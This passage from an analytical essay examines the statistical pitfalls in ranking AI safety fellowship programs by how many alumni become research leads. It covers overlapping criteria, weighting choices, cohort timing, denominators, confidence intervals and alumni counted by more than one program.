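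Two criteria can also rest on the same evidence. An alum gets credit for an adopted agenda only after helping to write it, so almost everyone who meets the adoption criterion also meets the authorship criterion. Suppose two of A's four alumni with adopted agendas, and one of B's two, meet only these two criteria. If the assessor treats authorship and adoption as one criterion, A falls to 12 leads (6.0 percent) and B to four (10.0 percent), while C stays at five (8.3 percent). B's advantage over C shrinks from 4.2 percentage points to 1.7. Position and supervision also overlap, because people who head teams usually supervise their members.

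Adding up the five rows for each program would be worse than either rule because it would count some people more than once. A would have 60 leads and B and C 19 each, a total of 98 among only 59 people.

### What a weighted score hides

A weighted score counts each criterion in proportion to its importance. The assessor can put any of the three programs first by changing the weights. The scores below are weighted averages of the rates in the first table.

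| Weights | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each criterion | 6.0 | 9.5 | 6.3 | B |
| 60% for position, 10% for each of the others | 6.0 | 7.3 | 10.7 | C |
| 80% for supervision, 5% for each of the others | 12.8 | 11.8 | 9.1 | A |

If the other four criteria are weighted equally, program C overtakes program B once position has about 40 percent of the weight. Program A ranks first only if supervision has more than two-thirds of the weight, which would be a fairly extreme view.

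People could defend quite different weights. A funder worried mainly about the shortage of supervisors would weight supervision heavily. Another, who agrees with Kairos (2026) that the field now lacks generalists more than researchers, might favor founders. More accurate data on alumni wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the field needs. If an assessor publishes only the final score, readers can't tell how much the ranking depends on the assessor's own view of those needs.

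Equal weights don't avoid the problem. Supervision is much more common than adoption in this example, so it accounts for half of A's score, while adoption accounts for a fifteenth. The assessor could correct for this by dividing each rate by the highest rate for that criterion, so that the best program on each criterion gets 1. The average scores would then be 0.83 for B, 0.48 for A and 0.43 for C. This moves A ahead of C, although the weights are still equal and no alum's record has changed.

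### Older cohorts have had more time

Programs also differ in how long ago their alumni finished. Suppose that in two equally good programs, 5 percent of participants lead research within one year of finishing, 10 percent within two years and 15 percent within three. One program trained most of its alumni three years ago, and the other has grown quickly since then.

| Time since finishing | Older program | Newer program |
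|---|---|---|
| Three years | 9 leads among 60 | 3 leads among 20 |
| Two years | 2 leads among 20 | 2 leads among 20 |
| One year | 1 lead among 20 | 3 leads among 60 |
| All alumni | 12 leads among 100 | 8 leads among 100 |

The older program appears to be 50 percent better. To correct this, the assessor should use the same observation window for everyone and leave out people who haven't reached the end of it. With a two-year window, the older program has eight leads among 80 alumni and the newer one has four among 40, so both have a rate of 10 percent. However, the newer program's rate now leaves out most of its alumni. A Kaplan–Meier curve, which medical researchers use when they have followed patients for different lengths of time, would include the recent alumni too.

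Recent cohorts had much lower funding rates than older ones in MATS's 2025 survey, at least partly because they had had less time to get funding. MATS also reported that around 10 percent of its alumni were founders when it had 446 alumni, and it still reported 10 percent at 631. Many of the new alumni had only just finished the program, so the 10 percent figure probably comes from an older group of alumni.

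A window that suited earlier cohorts may be too long for recent ones. Kairos used to think its top participants took one to three years to have an impact, but now estimates five to nine months for the most promising. It attributes the change mainly to people feeling more urgency about leaving university or other jobs. The estimate may be too optimistic, because recent participants who will take longer haven't had time to show results. It also concerns impact in general, and becoming a lead could take longer.

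If careers are speeding up, newer programs will look better even when all programs are measured over the same length of time. Comparing only cohorts that finished in the same year would largely solve this, but few programs have large enough cohorts.

### Who is in the denominator?

A rate also depends on whom the assessor counts as alumni. The obvious choice is everyone who took part, but public lists often omit some of them. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found 218 people from MATS on LinkedIn, about half of the 446 fellows MATS reported in late 2025. It found 67 from Pivotal, which now reports 129.

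Leads may be easier to find than other alumni, which would make the rate too high. The error is worse if the leads and the alumni are counted from different lists. Suppose 45 of MATS's 446 alumni, or 10 percent, are founders. If an assessor took all 45 from MATS's own records but divided by only the 218 alumni on LinkedIn, the rate would be 21 percent.

Leaving out people who no longer work in AI safety can change the order of the programs. In the invented example, A has the highest rate on supervision, 15 percent, and C the lowest, 10 percent. Suppose 160 of A's alumni and 30 of C's still work in the field, including everyone who supervises. Among those who stayed, A's rate is 18.8 percent (30/160) and C's is 20 percent (6/30), so C now ranks above A because half of C's alumni left the field.

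It is easier to justify leaving out people who never intended to do research, such as participants on a track for founders. But the assessor should decide whom to exclude by the track they entered, not the job they ended up in. Otherwise, the denominator could leave out a participant who wanted to lead research, failed, and took a job in operations.

Some counts can't be converted into rates. Kairos identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs, but didn't say how many participants it had checked. An AI agent searched for people's current jobs, and Kairos reviewed each result by hand. The same method could identify research leads, and it would give a rate if Kairos started from a complete list of participants.

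### How much can two leads show?

Small programs can have very high or low rates by chance. MATS has 218 alumni and PIBBSS has 31 in the LinkedIn dataset. If, hypothetically, five of the MATS alumni and two of the PIBBSS alumni were leads, the rates would be 2.3 percent and 6.5 percent, and PIBBSS would appear nearly three times as good at producing leads.

A 95 percent confidence interval shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with these results. The Wilson interval is a standard version that works fairly well for small counts:

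(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of alumni and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For two leads among 31 alumni, this is

(0.1265 ± 0.1064) / 1.124, or about 1.8 to 20.7 percent.

| | Leads (invented) | Alumni in the dataset | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 5 | 218 | 2.3% | 1.0% to 5.3% |
| PIBBSS | 2 | 31 | 6.5% | 1.8% to 20.7% |

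The intervals overlap, so the assessor has little reason to rank PIBBSS above MATS. If both programs had the same underlying rate of 2.8 percent, a group of 31 would contain two or more leads about one time in five. PIBBSS's rate would halve to 3.2 percent if one of its two leads didn't qualify.

Most readers of a ranking want to know how a program would do with similar participants in the future. For that purpose, 31 people is a small sample, even if they are all of the program's alumni. Counting all the alumni eliminates sampling error only if the question is what happened to those people.

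Most of the first-place rankings in the three-program example are also uncertain. A's 15 percent on supervision has an interval of 10.7 to 20.6 percent, which overlaps heavily with B's interval of 5.5 to 26.1 percent. B's lead over A on grants is more convincing, because B's interval is 7.1 to 29.1 percent and A's is 1.4 to 6.4 percent, but B's interval on grants still overlaps with C's.

Rates from early follow-ups are also uncertain. MATS found that one of the 36 scholars in its spring 2024 extension had co-founded an organization within five months, a rate of 2.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 14.2 percent). This is compatible with the usual rate of 10 percent, even before allowing for the short follow-up period.

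The real uncertainty is usually larger than the interval shows. The formula assumes that the assessor classified everyone correctly and that people's outcomes are independent, but assessors often disagree and founders tend to start organizations together.

### A trial with real alumni

Public pages contain just enough information to apply two of the criteria to a few people. In 2026 MATS featured 13 alumni on its home page. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a summary of what all 12 fellows in its 2024 cohort did next. The table counts only roles that the profiles mention and that began after the program. It counts any mentoring of junior researchers, however brief, as supervision.

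| Rule | MATS, 13 featured alumni | IAPS, all 12 fellows from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Founded or heads any organization or team | 5 | 0 |
| Founded or heads a group that mainly does research | 3 | 0 |
| Has mentored junior researchers | 2 | 0 |
| Meets the first or third rule | 6 | 0 |
| Meets both the first and third rules | 1 | 0 |

The five MATS alumni who founded or head something are Marius Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland, Joseph Bloom, Thomas Larsen and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who co-founded PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI models. A definition that requires a research group excludes Larsen, who founded an advocacy group. It is unclear whether Feuillade-Montixi meets that definition, so the table leaves him out. Kay Kozaronek's profile mentions work on a new organization but not whether Kozaronek founded it.

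Only Bloom's and Nina Panickssery's profiles mention mentoring, and of the two, only Bloom also heads a team. Switching between team leadership and mentoring as the criterion therefore changes most of the names as well as the total. Hobbhahn's profile doesn't mention mentoring, but MATS described him as a mentor on another page. Including that page would raise the mentoring count from two to three and the number who meet both criteria from one to two.

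For IAPS, the founding date matters more than the choice of criterion. Jamie Bernardi co-founded BlueDot Impact before he joined the fellowship. Counting BlueDot regardless of its date would raise the IAPS founding rate from zero to 8 percent.

These figures can't be used to rank the two programs. MATS chose its 13 people to attract applicants. Of these, 38 percent founded or head something, which is almost four times the share of founders MATS reports among its alumni. IAPS included a whole cohort, but it published the summary only months after the fellowship ended, and its fellows work mainly on policy. With only 12 people, a count of zero is compatible with an underlying rate of up to 24 percent.

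Other public lists give even less information. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of the more than 200 fellows ERA has supported. It gives their employers but not their roles, so an assessor can't apply either criterion. It also lists Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but her profile on the same page gives Microsoft as her current employer.

### Alumni of several programs

More than one program can count the same lead. AI Safety Camp lists two founders of Apollo Research and one of Leap Labs among its alumni, and MATS includes both organizations among those its own alumni co-founded. If the camp's two Apollo founders are Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, the two who call themselves cofounders, then both programs count Hobbhahn. Pivotal and MATS both mention PRISM Eval, but they may be counting different founders. Confirming any of these overlaps would require the names of the founders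 each program counts.

Each program can reasonably include a shared alum in its own total, but anyone adding up the totals should count each person once.

Crediting people who did several fellowships to only one program would create a new bias. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 17 of the 84 ERA alumni (20 percent) did another fellowship afterward, compared with 15 of the 218 MATS alumni (7 percent), so crediting only the last program would tend to lower ERA's count more. MATS would tend to lose more if only the first program were credited, because 15 percent of its alumni had already done another fellowship, compared with about 10 percent of ERA's. LinkedIn profiles probably understate how much less selective programs contribute, since people are less likely to list them.

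A program could also report how many of its leads attended no other program. Kairos says that many of the 80 people it identified had taken part only in its own programs, which strengthens its case for credit. Most other programs could collect this number with one question in an alumni survey.
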